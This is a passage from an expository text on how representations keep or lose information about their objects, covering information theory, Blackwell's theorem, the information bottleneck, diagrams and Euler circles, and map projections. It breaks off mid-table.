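Another proposal is that a vehicle represents whatever caused it to have its structure. Bartels suggests this for photographs. It rules out the boulder, since no traffic light made it warm up. Isaac also wants a mechanism that produces the match. His best example is from the late 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that the eye and its nerves carry the visual scene to these cells in an orderly way, but not which features of the scene the cells respond to. Spots of light had no effect. Then a slide went too far into the projector and sent a line moving across the cat's view, and a cell fired. Knowing the mechanism was useful because it gave them good reason to expect a match before they could say which features of the scene the cells' activity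 matched.

A causal link doesn't settle which of its many causes a vehicle represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cell like this responds to an edge in the image, to the boundary between two objects and to a small piece of texture. A causal link also leaves little room for error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If a group of brain cells represents whatever sets it off, and both faces and outlets do, then it represents "a face or an outlet" and is never wrong.

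Teleological theories avoid this by defining a representation's content in terms of its function. On Ruth Millikan's account, a honeybee's dance represents the location of nectar because bees that followed such dances found food, and natural selection preserved the arrangement for that reason. A dance that sends bees to an empty field is therefore wrong, even if it came about in the usual way.

Nicholas Shea applies a similar idea to structure. On his account, the system has to exploit the match, which means that it must respond to the relation in the vehicle and that the corresponding relation in the world must matter for its tasks. Suppose a rat has a brain cell for each place in a maze, cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and the rat plans its route by running through these links. Given enough cells, some set of pairs among them also matches the street plan of Paris.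 But nothing in the rat's brain responds to that set, and the streets of Paris make no difference to how the rat finds its food.

Of the four remedies, this is the most convincing answer to Newman, because it explains why one match counts and others don't. But it doesn't always settle what a vehicle represents. Part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark moving spots and makes the frog snap at prey. Researchers have known this for decades and still disagree about whether the response represents food or small moving objects, because frogs have survived by snapping at things that were both.

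For neural networks, the remedy needs a further restriction on the key. Researchers swap parts of a hidden state to test what a network uses. The maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues pass every such test, but they do so by putting the network into hidden states that no input would produce. How the network behaves in those states is poor evidence of what it uses without intervention.

### Information that is present, usable or used

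Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that the system could use. The signals leaving the eye carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple decoder could extract it only after several more stages of processing. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. For example, intervening in one area of monkeys' brains has changed their judgements of which way a field of dots is moving.

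Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. A person who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it may store something that will be useful once she learns the language, and a researcher who looks only for states in current use would miss it. Problems arise when researchers treat evidence for one level as evidence for another. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their published work, and none placed it at a lower level.

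Their example of prism glasses shows why the difference matters for faithfulness. The prisms flip the image that enters the eyes, and at first the wearer reaches to the left for a cup that is on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But each position of the cup still produces its own distinct pattern, so her visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, and there is no error at Level 1.

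At Level 3, the error is in how the rest of the system uses the pattern. Her brain still interprets it as it did without the glasses, so it places the cup on the left. If she keeps the glasses on and learns to reach correctly, her brain will interpret the pattern differently, though the glasses will still supply the same information.

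## What is lost, and when the loss matters

A representation *loses* a distinction when it represents two different states of the object in the same way. A thermometer that moves in one-centimetre steps does this with nearby temperatures, and human vision does it when two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look the same colour. A representation can also mislead without losing any information, as prism glasses do.

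When a representation merges two states of its object, the vehicle is the same for both, so nobody can tell them apart by studying it more closely. The merger matters only to users whose questions call for different answers in those states.

### Entropy and mutual information

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced a way to measure how much a signal tells its receiver. *Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about the object before looking. If its possible states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

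*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, and it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. A coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time has an entropy of only half a bit per toss, because guessing heads is usually right.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing the vehicle reduces this uncertainty. If *W* is the state of the object and *R* is the vehicle,

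*I*(*W*; *R*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *R*),

where *H*(*W* | *R*) is the average entropy that remains after someone has seen *R*. Suppose that *W* is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and *R* records only the first digit. A reader who sees a 0 still has two possibilities left, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Now suppose somebody makes a second representation, *S*, from *R* alone, as when an office photocopies a photograph. The *data-processing inequality* is the theorem that *S* cannot contain more information about the object than *R* does:

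*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *R*).

The proof uses the fact that further evidence never increases uncertainty on average, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists as a basic property of entropy. So a person with both *R* and *S* is, on average, no more uncertain about *W* than a person with only *S*. But *S* came from *R*, so a person who has *R* learns nothing more about *W* from *S*. Therefore *R* alone leaves no more uncertainty about *W*, on average, than *S* alone.

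Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate cannot recover differences that the blur has erased. If the blur has made a 3 and an 8 look the same, a clear 3 or 8 in the sharpened picture comes from the software's assumptions about number plates, not from the car.

### The four-state world

Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, use the same four states to compare the amount of information in a representation with how well it serves a task. (Their interest came from the debate over whether evolution favours accurate perception.) An agent sees only which category the current state belongs to and then has to answer a question about the state. These are two of the representations they consider, with the best possible score on each of three questions:

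| States that share a category | Information about the world | What is the first digit? | What is the second digit? | Do the digits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 00 with 10 only | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |

The second representation has three categories: 01, 11, and "00 or 10". Half the time the state is 01 or 11, and the agent knows it exactly, so it has 2 bits of information. The other half, the agent knows only that the state is 00 or 10, so it has 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits.

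To name the first digit, however, the agent has to tell 00 from 10, the only distinction the second representation loses. With that representation, the agent must give the same answer in both states and is wrong in one of them, so it scores 75 per cent. The first representation loses two distinctions, 00 from 01 and 10 from 11, but neither affects the answer. It carries 1 bit of information about the first digit, while the second carries half a bit.

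An agent that did not know which of the three questions was coming would do better with the second representation, which averages 83 per cent across them, against 67 per cent for the first. When the question is not known in advance, the representation with more information is often the better choice. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared all 15 ways of sorting the four states in pairs, on each of the three questions and on every average of two or three of them. The representation with more information did better in 296 of the 735 comparisons, and the one with less did better in 60. In the rest, the two had equal scores or equal amounts of information. These proportions would be different in another world with other questions.

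None of the 60 cases arose from only deleting distinctions. If a representation keeps every distinction that another makes and adds more, its best score can't be lower, because the agent can ignore the additions. For example, an agent can still answer "1" to both after the category "10 or 11" is split in two. The finer representation did better in 90 of 135 such comparisons and equally well in the other 45. This assumes that the agent uses the best rule and that extra distinctions take up no memory or time. If they do, a coarser representation may be worth having.

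### Blackwell's theorem

The American statistician David Blackwell proved a much more general result in the early 1950s, which also covers representations that involve chance, such as a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Test B is a *garbling* of test A if somebody could generate B's results from A's by merging outcomes or adding random errors, without examining the patient again. Blackwell's theorem is that these two statements are equivalent:

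- B is a garbling of A.
- Whatever the decision, the payoffs and the initial probabilities, someone who uses A as well as possible does at least as well on average as someone who uses B.

The first statement implies the second because a doctor with A's result can add the random errors herself and then do whatever she would have done with B's (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*).

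The converse is harder to prove. If B is not a garbling of A, then B lets the doctor match her actions to her patients' conditions in some way that A does not. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* represents each way of matching actions to conditions as a point in space. The points that A allows form a region without dents or holes, so a flat surface can separate this region from the point that only B allows. The slope of the surface gives payoffs under which the doctor does better with B.

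Suppose half of all patients have an illness, and a test for it is right three-quarters of the time. One run of the test is a garbling of two independent runs, since a doctor who has both results can ignore the second. If she only wants to guess correctly as often as possible, the second run doesn't help. She is right 75 per cent of the time with or without it, because two conflicting results put the chance of illness back at 50 per cent. But if she operates only when she is at least 90 per cent sure that the patient is ill, she needs the second run, because one positive result makes her 75 per cent sure and two make her 90 per cent sure.

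The theorem leaves most pairs of representations unranked. It does not rank the two in the table, for example, because each does better than the other on some question.

Mutual information would rank any such pair, but its ranking can be wrong for a particular decision. Rauh and colleagues give an example that amounts to an instrument with a light that is always off in state A, on two-thirds of the time in state B, and always on in state C. A and B are equally likely. The user is paid for telling B from C, and her actions in A don't affect her pay. The light is a poor guide because it is usually on in B and always on in C.

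Now suppose that whenever the true state is A or B, someone feeds the instrument one of the two at random. This destroys information about the object, but the light now comes on only a third of the time when the true state is B, and the user's average payoff rises from 3/8 to 1/2. Merging states before a measurement can help the user because it changes how the instrument responds to the states she cares about. Merging them afterwards can never help a user who already uses the result optimally.

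### Loss that costs nothing

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability *p*, and a statistician flips it ten times to estimate *p*. There are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails but only 11 possible numbers of heads. If she writes down only the number of heads, she can't tell afterward which of the 120 sequences with seven heads occurred, for example.

Each of these 120 sequences has the same probability, *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the product. Once she knows there were seven heads, the sequences are all equally likely whatever *p* is, so learning which one occurred would give her no more evidence about *p*. The count is a *sufficient statistic* for *p*, which means it has all the information about *p* that the full sequence has.

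She can no longer answer other questions, such as whether the first flip was heads. The count is also sufficient only if *p* stays the same and the flips don't influence each other. If somebody bent the coin after the fifth flip, the order would matter, and a statistician who kept only the count would have thrown away the evidence that *p* had changed.

Ideally, a representation for a given task would be *sufficient*, keeping everything the task needs, and *minimal*, containing nothing else. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions have no exact statistic of this kind. A short summary therefore usually leaves out something the task needs.

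### The price of accuracy

Rate-distortion theory, which also began with Shannon, gives the smallest number of bits that will keep errors below a chosen level. The *distortion* *D* is the average error that a user will tolerate, and *R*(*D*), the *rate*, is the minimum number of bits per symbol that achieves it. For a long string of fair coin flips, with *D* as the fraction that the copy gets wrong,

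*R*(*D*) = 1 − *H*(*D*)

for any *D* up to one half, where *H*(*D*) is the entropy of an event with probability *D*. An event with a probability of 11 per cent has an entropy of almost exactly half a bit, so someone who can tolerate 11 per cent errors needs only half as many bits. Even 1 per cent errors would save 8 per cent of the bits.

No method can do better. If a fraction *D* of the flips in a copy are wrong, locating the errors takes at most *H*(*D*) further bits per flip. The copy and these corrections together reproduce the original, which takes 1 bit per flip, so the copy must use at least 1 − *H*(*D*) bits per flip.

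A simple way to halve the bits is to keep every other flip and guess the rest. Half of the guesses will be wrong, so the overall error rate is 25 per cent. Codes that handle long blocks of flips at once can get closer to this limit. They use a limited list of blocks and record which one on the list is closest to the original.

The formula counts all errors equally, although some errors usually matter more to users than others. In a bank balance, a wrong first digit is worse than a wrong last digit. Somebody therefore has to choose a measure of distortion before the theory can give a rate. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) describes lossy compression as "an implicit decision about what is relevant", and gives the example of image compression, where the algorithm preserves some features and discards others.

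### The information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed choosing a variable that a summary should help to predict, instead of choosing a measure of distortion. Their example is speech, where the variable is the words spoken. A transcript has far lower entropy than a recording, yet it keeps all the information about which words the speaker used. It is easy to name the words as the variable, but it would be very hard to write a formula for how bad each possible change to the sound wave is.

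Let *X* be the original signal, *Y* the variable that matters and *T* the summary. The method looks for the summary that minimises

*I*(*T*; *X*) − *β* *I*(*T*; *Y*).

The first term is the amount of information the summary keeps about the signal, and the second is the amount it keeps about what matters. The number *β* is the weight on the second term relative to the first. When *β* is zero, the best summary puts every signal into one category and so keeps no information. As *β* grows, the best summary becomes finer.

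In the four-state world, with the first digit as *Y*, a one-category representation scores 0. The two-category representation from the table scores 1 − *β*, and the three-category one scores 1.5 − 0.5*β*. Lower is better, so the two-category representation is the best of the three when *β* is greater than 1.

The mathematics still yields a measure of distortion. Merging two signals loses little information about *Y* if they lead to similar predictions about *Y*, and none if the predictions are the same. This is why a statistician can merge all the sequences with seven heads when estimating *p*.

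The user still decides what matters, now by choosing *Y*. If *Y* is the speaker's identity, a few seconds of the voice may be a good summary, while a transcript is a poor one. The method also requires knowing how often each signal occurs with each value of *Y*, which researchers normally have to estimate from data.

Neuroscientists have used the method to study which stimuli a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly distinguishes. It is less clear that the method can explain how neural networks learn. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby analysed the layers of a network as a series of bottlenecks. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) recounts that researchers later argued these results depended on the particular setup.

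### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard a representation is to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, even though it is nearly useless to any real eavesdropper.

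Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The *usable information* in *X* about *Y* is

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the reader's uncertainty about *Y* when she predicts it with the best method in *V* without seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is her uncertainty when she can see *X*. If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

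Suppose a reader of the four-state world can only multiply each digit by a weight, add the results and answer "different" if the total is above some threshold. She can see both digits, so she has all the information needed to tell whether they differ. But whatever weights she chooses, her totals for 00 and 11 have the same sum as her totals for 01 and 10. The totals for 01 and 10 therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are not, so she gets at most three of the four states right.

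If somebody works out for her whether the two digits differ and writes the answer down as a third digit, she can get all four cases right. The third digit adds no information, since it follows from the other two. But for a reader who uses logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of the digits into a probability, the usable information about whether the two digits differ rises from 0 bits to 1.

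Xu and colleagues describe such increases in usable information as violating the data-processing inequality. A better description, from *Data Checklist* (2024), is that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The inequality still holds, since it is a theorem about mutual information.

Usable information depends on the question as well as the reader. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also assume a limited reader, but they do not specify a question. They measure how much structure such a reader can learn from data, separately from whatever looks random to her. In the Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules decide which squares of a grid are filled at each step. A reader with unlimited computing power needs only the rules and the starting position to work out every later step. A limited reader can do better by learning which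 shapes recur as they move across the grid and how they behave when they meet. Running the rules therefore lets her learn structure that she did not get directly from the rules. Finzi and colleagues caution that a high score does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

### Object identity in the visual system

The visual system makes information usable on a large scale. A car produces a different pattern of activity in the retina whenever it moves, turns or passes into shadow. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe each pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. All the patterns one car can produce form a curved surface in this space. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The sheets don't merge, so the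 information about which object is present survives, but no flat cut through the ball separates one sheet from the rest.

A reader makes a flat cut by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, and a single neuron can do something similar. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, each stage of visual processing flattens the surfaces and pulls them apart a little more. By the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage on the pathway that recognises objects, a weighted sum is enough to tell a car from other things. They stress that the brain only reformats information along the way and creates none. Monkeys and humans do all this in less than a fifth of a second.

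*Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports a similar change in rats. Single neurons in a later visual area were typically two to four times better at telling objects apart despite changes in their appearance than neurons in the first visual area. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which limits what a whole area can pass on, because a single later neuron can combine signals from many earlier ones. Each neuron carried only a few thousandths of a bit of this information, so the researchers also took weighted sums over whole groups of neurons, and these also improved steeply from area to area.

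Whether information in the retina is usable depends on who is reading it. Baker and colleagues observe that the retina's owner has a suitable decoder in the rest of her brain, while an outsider with only a simple decoder does not. They compare the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which is useful only to people who have the key and can apply it.

Recent recordings suggest that the usual choice of decoder underestimates the information in the later stages. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) analyses the responses of two macaques to 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories. The earliest signals to pass between brain areas mostly concerned simple visual features, and information about categories came later. Decoders that used the changes in activity over time were significantly better at identifying the category. A decoder that uses activity from a single moment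 would miss the information in these changes, even though it is present in the neurons' activity.

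## What diagrams, pictures and sentences force a user to say

Users often want a representation to leave out a distinction, but not every medium allows this. A user can write the word "triangle" without specifying the triangle's size or angles, but anyone who draws a triangle has to give it particular angles, even to make a point about triangles in general.

George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), used the triangle to argue against John Locke's account of general ideas. Locke had written that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Berkeley invites his readers to look for such an idea in their own minds, and clearly expects them to find none. He thinks the word "triangle" does not need one. Its definition, a flat surface with three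 straight sides, leaves size, colour and angles open, so the word can stand for any triangle.

If a teacher uses a right-angled triangle on the board to prove that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, how does she know the result holds for other triangles? Berkeley answers that she never mentions the right angle in her proof, so it would have worked just as well for a triangle without one.

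She still needs to know which features of the drawing she may rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) describes Ken Manders's discovery that Euclid followed a consistent rule. Euclid takes from a drawing only what would survive small changes to it, such as the fact that one angle lies inside another. He proves in the text that two angles are equal rather than judging it by eye, because the slightest slip of the pen would make the drawn angles unequal. In effect, his key gives no meaning to the exact sizes of the angles on the page.

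### Specificity

Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call a system of representation *specific* if it requires users to specify certain kinds of information. In the strictest systems, every diagram fits exactly one model, meaning one possible situation with all the relevant details settled. A seating plan is close to this strictest kind. A host who knows only that Ann will sit next to Bob can write that in a sentence, but on the plan she has to put Ann on Bob's left or right.

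Most real systems are less strict, because conventions let one diagram cover several models. The host could draw a double arrow between two names to mean that these guests may swap places. But each convention covers only some cases. The arrow cannot express that Carol will sit by the window only if Dan stays at home.

Sentences can also force a speaker to be specific. An English speaker can mention a cousin without revealing the cousin's sex, while a French speaker has to choose between *cousin* and *cousine*. Stenning and Oberlander point out that one could even restrict a logical language until each expression had only one model.

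### All the facts and only the facts

The computer scientist Jock Mackinlay needed a way to test charts for unwanted content because he was writing a program to design them automatically. In *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (1986), he requires a chart to encode all the facts in a given set and no others.

A chart that places one mark per car along a price axis can't show that a car sells at two prices, because a mark can't be in two places. The designer could let each mark stand for one car at one price, but readers would probably still take two marks for two cars.

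Mackinlay's example of a chart that shows too much is a bar chart of the country each car comes from. The bars differ in length, which implies an order that countries don't have and suggests that American cars are longer or better than the rest. Mackinlay prefers a grid with cars along one side, countries along the other, and a mark where each car meets its country. The countries still appear in some order along the edge. Readers ignore this by convention, though Mackinlay admits that some people read meaning into it. So whether a chart passes his test depends on the key its readers actually use, as it did for the Underground passengers who took drawn distances for real ones.

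### Free rides and forced choices

Some of the content a medium adds is welcome. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler drew a circle for each class of things. A circle inside another means that everything in the inner circle's class is also in the outer circle's class, and two separate circles mean that the classes share no members.

Suppose that all the violinists in a village belong to its orchestra, and that nobody in the orchestra belongs to the rowing club. A user can show this by drawing circle A for the violinists inside circle B for the orchestra, and circle C for the rowers outside B. This also separates A from C without a separate step, so a reader can see that no violinist belongs to the rowing club. Shimojima, in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* (2002), calls this a *free ride*. A reader with only the two sentences would have to infer the conclusion.

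Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima (2016), in *Effective Representation of Information*, report a general result about free rides. A reader given a list of statements that one set includes or equals another can observe only the statements on the list, whereas an Euler diagram with the same content lets her observe every statement of this kind that follows from them. They conclude that a diagram is sometimes worth infinitely many such statements. This overstates the diagram's advantage, because for any fixed number of sets nearly all of these statements are rewordings of a finite few. The result also covers only what a reader can observe, and she might notice much less.

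The same circles can force a user to specify something that a sentence leaves open. Suppose that all the violinists and all the cellists belong to the orchestra. This doesn't settle whether anyone plays both instruments, but the person drawing must place the two circles inside the orchestra's circle so that they are apart, overlap, coincide, or lie one inside the other. If she draws them apart, a reader may wrongly conclude that nobody plays both. Shimojima calls this forced choice *over-specificity*.

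Euler dealt with one such case, the premises "no A is B" and "some C is A", by drawing three diagrams. He claimed that the conclusion "some C is not B" could be read off all of them. The logician John Venn objected in 1881 that such circles show how classes are actually related, when people often want to express their "imperfect knowledge" of that relation.

### When the medium adds a falsehood

In the orchestra example, one of the possible drawings is right, even if nobody knows which. *Logical and Diagrammatic Reasoning* (Lemon and Pratt, 1997) describes facts that no drawing of a certain kind represents correctly.

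Suppose students are taking exams in algebra, biology, chemistry and divinity, and for any three of these subjects, at least one student takes all three. There may still be no student who takes all four, because there could be just four students who each skip a different subject. But if we draw a circle for each subject, and an overlap means that some student takes all the subjects involved, the drawing will always show a student who takes all four.

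The reason is Helly's theorem, which states that for four or more *convex* regions in the plane, if every three share a point, then all of them share a point. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays within it, as with circles and ellipses but not crescents.

The case of four regions has a short proof. Some student skips only algebra, so there must be a point *a* on the page that lies in the other three regions. In the same way, there are points *b*, *c* and *d* for the students who skip only biology, chemistry and divinity. Four points on a flat page can be arranged in two ways:

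- One point, say *d*, lies in the triangle formed by the others. Since *a*, *b* and *c* are all in the divinity region and that region is convex, it contains the whole triangle, including *d*. But *d* is also in the other three regions.
- The points pair off so that the lines joining them cross, say *ab* and *cd*. Both *a* and *b* are in the chemistry and divinity regions, so the crossing point is too. Both *c* and *d* are in the algebra and biology regions, so the crossing point is in those as well.

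Either way, some point lies in all four regions.

Helly's theorem doesn't constrain regions that can bend, but they have another limit. Imagine five clubs with no members in common, and ten committees, one for each pair of clubs, with members from both. Nobody sits on two committees, and no committee includes anyone from a third club. This arrangement is possible, but drawing it with one-piece regions would mean joining every two of five areas by a separate strip without any strips crossing, which can't be done on a flat page. As far as Lemon and Pratt know, convex regions in the plane are safe for up to three sets, and one-piece regions of any shape for up to eight.

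Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, trace the strengths and weaknesses of diagrams and other stand-ins to the constraints that govern them. Drawing certain premises can force the diagram to include a further feature, which stands for some fact under the diagram's key. A user can safely infer that fact if the premises also force it to be true of the object. This is Hertz's requirement again, that what follows from an image must represent what follows from the thing pictured.

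The free ride with the rowers is safe because circles and groups of people obey the same rule: if A is inside B, and B is outside C, then A is outside C. With the violinists and cellists, the two circles must only stand in some relation to each other, which is also true of the two groups. The mistake is to treat the particular relation someone chose to draw as a consequence of the premises. Helly's theorem has no counterpart for groups of students, so it is unsafe to infer from the diagram that somebody takes all four examinations.

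Shared constraints also help expose contradictions. A user can write that all violinists are in the orchestra, that nobody in the orchestra rows and that some violinists row, but can't draw all three statements with Euler's circles. The failed attempt shows that they conflict. But such a failure proves a contradiction only if the medium has no extra constraints. The examination results can't be drawn with circles either, though they are consistent.

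### Why diagrams save search

Even when a diagram and a list of sentences contain the same information, one may be much easier to use. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. Two such representations are also *computationally equivalent* if any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other.

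In Larkin and Simon's first example, two weights hang in balance from ropes that run over three pulleys. Working out that the second weight is five times as heavy as the first takes seven steps, each of which applies a rule such as "the tension is the same on both sides of a pulley". They wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements and assumed a solver who reads through the list to find what each step needs. This solver has to check 138 items in all. Solving the problem with a diagram takes the same seven steps but almost no searching, because what each step needs is usually next to where the last one ended.

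The writer of the list must also invent names, because the reader needs a label such as "W2" to know that two statements far apart concern the same weight. In a diagram, the reader can see this from the weight's position.

Their second example is a geometry problem about two lines that cross between two parallel lines. The problem asks for a proof that the two resulting triangles are congruent, but it doesn't mention their corners, sides or angles. Larkin and Simon's program took 41 steps to add 78 such items to the list, and then only five steps of geometry to finish the proof. A person who draws the four lines can see the triangles without deriving them.

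These figures show how a diagram can save work, but not how much time it saves people. Larkin and Simon assumed that the eye picks out triangles with almost no effort, and an index to the list of statements would have reduced the number of checks below 138. The gain also depends on the reader. A chess expert sees at a glance that a column of the board is open, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not have learned how to draw inferences from them.

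### Easy inference against flexible expression

Shimojima argues that what makes diagrams easy to reason with also makes them inflexible. His example is a table with a row for each model of printer and a column for each function. A circle means the model has the function, and a blank means it doesn't. Suppose model A has functions 1 and 3, B has 3 and 4, and C has 1, 3 and 6. Filling in these rows leaves the second column empty, so a reader can see that none of the three has function 2.

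Now suppose we know only that exactly two of the three models have function 1. The table can't show this fact alone, because we would have to choose which two and fill in every other cell. With three models and six functions, 98,304 tables are compatible with what we know. A question mark for "unknown" would help with the other columns, but three question marks in the first column would lose the fact that exactly two models have function 1.

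Because every cell in the table has a definite value, a reader can find patterns just by looking, but a writer can't leave anything open. Stenning and Oberlander (1997), in *A cognitive theory of graphical and linguistic reasoning*, likewise hold that graphics are easier to process because they limit abstraction.

Shimojima doesn't claim that the two always go together, and he names Venn diagrams as a partial exception. Venn began with circles that overlap in every possible way, and gave the overlaps no meaning. We shade a region to state that it is empty. For the violinists and cellists, we shade the parts of both circles that lie outside the orchestra and leave the rest unshaded, so we don't have to decide whether anyone plays both instruments.

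The free ride about the rowers also remains. One premise shades the region for violinists outside the orchestra, and the other shades the region for rowers in it. Together, the shaded regions cover the whole overlap between violinists and rowers, but seeing this takes more care than seeing that two circles are apart.

Venn's method can handle even the four examinations. We draw four ellipses that overlap in every combination and shade the middle if nobody takes all four subjects. This counts against Lemon and Pratt's conclusion that diagrams have little to offer abstract reasoning, since their results apply to diagrams whose key makes an overlap mean that the sets share a member. But each additional set doubles the number of regions, so a Venn diagram for ten sets has 1,024. Charles Peirce later added symbols and connecting lines to express "some" and "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia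 of Philosophy, he admitted that the result was very complex, and it lost most of the visual clarity of Euler's circles.

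## Fitting an object into the wrong geometry: flat maps, plots and vectors

Helly's theorem limits what circles on a page can show about groups of students, even though students and examinations have no geometry. The Earth's surface does have a geometry, which differs from that of a flat page.

Suppose somebody draws a map with the North Pole in the middle and wants every distance on it to be right, apart from the overall scale. The places at distance *r* from the Pole, measured along the ground, form a circle. On the map they must also lie at distance *r* from the Pole, so they form a circle with circumference 2π*r*. On the globe, the circle is shorter. If the Earth's radius is *R*, a traveller who goes a distance *r* from the Pole moves through an angle of *r*/*R* radians as seen from the Earth's centre. This puts her *R* sin(*r*/*R*) away from the Earth's axis, so the circle through her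 position has circumference

2π*R* sin(*r*/*R*).

On a globe, the circumference of a circle at distance *r* from the Pole is always less than the 2π*r* it would be on a flat surface. A flat map can have the right distances from the Pole or the right distances around the circle, but not both.

For the equator, *r* is a quarter of the Earth's circumference, or π*R*/2. The sine is then 1 and the true circumference is 2π*R*. The circle on the map has circumference 2π × π*R*/2 = π²*R*, which is π/2 times as long. So a map that shows distances correctly along every line from the Pole stretches the equator by 57 per cent.

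The same argument works around any other point, so no flat map of any region is perfect. For small regions the error hardly matters. If a town map shows everything within 10 kilometres of the town hall, its outer circle represents a length of about 63 kilometres, which is only 2.6 centimetres more than the true length.

In 1827 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved a theorem that explains which surfaces have this problem. He showed that a surface's *Gaussian curvature* depends only on distances measured within the surface. One way to find it at a point is to draw a small circle of radius *r* around the point, measure its circumference *C*, and calculate

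3(2π*r* − *C*) / (π*r*³).

As *r* shrinks, this approaches the curvature, which is 1/*R*² on a sphere and 0 on a plane. A map that kept all distances would also keep the circumference of every circle, and therefore the curvature, so no such map can exist between a sphere and a plane. A cylinder has zero curvature in this sense, which is why a label peeled off a tin can be laid flat, while orange peel tears when flattened.

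### Tissot's ellipses and Mercator's map

Every flat map distorts something, so mapmakers need to know what it distorts and where. In the nineteenth century, the French cartographer Nicolas Tissot devised a way to find out by examining how a tiny circle on the globe appears on the map. Goldberg and Gott explain in *Flexion and Skewness in Map Projections of the Earth* (2007) that the circle's image is always an ellipse. The map stretches the circle by a factor of *a* along the ellipse's long axis and *b* along its short axis.

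If *a* = *b* everywhere, the map gets small shapes right, and cartographers call it *conformal*. If the product *ab* is the same everywhere, the map gets relative areas right, and they call it *equal-area*. No flat map can be both, because *a* and *b* would then have a single value everywhere, and the map would keep all distances.

Gerardus Mercator's map of 1569 shows every circle of latitude as a line as long as the equator. The true length of the circle at latitude *φ* is cos *φ* times that of the equator, so the map stretches it by 1/cos *φ*. The map is conformal, meaning it preserves angles and therefore small shapes, so it must stretch north–south distances by the same factor. This is why the lines of latitude get further apart towards the poles. At 60° north the cosine is one half, so the map doubles lengths and quadruples areas. At the poles the factor is infinite, so no Mercator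 map can include them.

Sailors accepted this because a straight line on Mercator's map is a course with a constant compass bearing, though usually not the shortest route. Goldberg and Gott point out that the border between the United States and Canada along the 49th parallel looks straight on the map, but the straightest route between its ends, in Washington State and Minnesota, runs entirely through Canada.

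### Can one number measure a map's fidelity?

Many world maps compromise by distorting both shapes and areas slightly. To compare such maps, Goldberg and Gott measure six kinds of error. For two of these errors, they imagine a truck driving straight ahead at constant speed on the globe and follow its image on the map.

- *Shape*: how far Tissot's ellipses are from circles.
- *Area*: how much the ellipses vary in size.
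- *Bending*, or "flexion": how much the truck's image turns.
- *Lopsidedness*, or "skewness": how much the truck's image speeds up or slows down.
- *Distance*: how far the distances between random pairs of places are from the right proportions.
- *Cuts*: the length of the edges at which the map separates places that are next to each other on the globe.

They divide each error by its value for a simple reference map, which plots longitude and latitude as a square grid. They then square the results and add them up. Lower scores are better, with a globe scoring 0 and the reference map scoring 6 by definition. In 2007 the best map was the Winkel Tripel, which National Geographic uses for its world maps.

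Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei (2021), in *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel*, propose a disc with the northern hemisphere on the front and the southern hemisphere on the back. Each side is exact along every line from its pole. These are the squared errors for three maps:

| Error | Mercator | Winkel Tripel | Double-sided disc |
|---|---|---|---|
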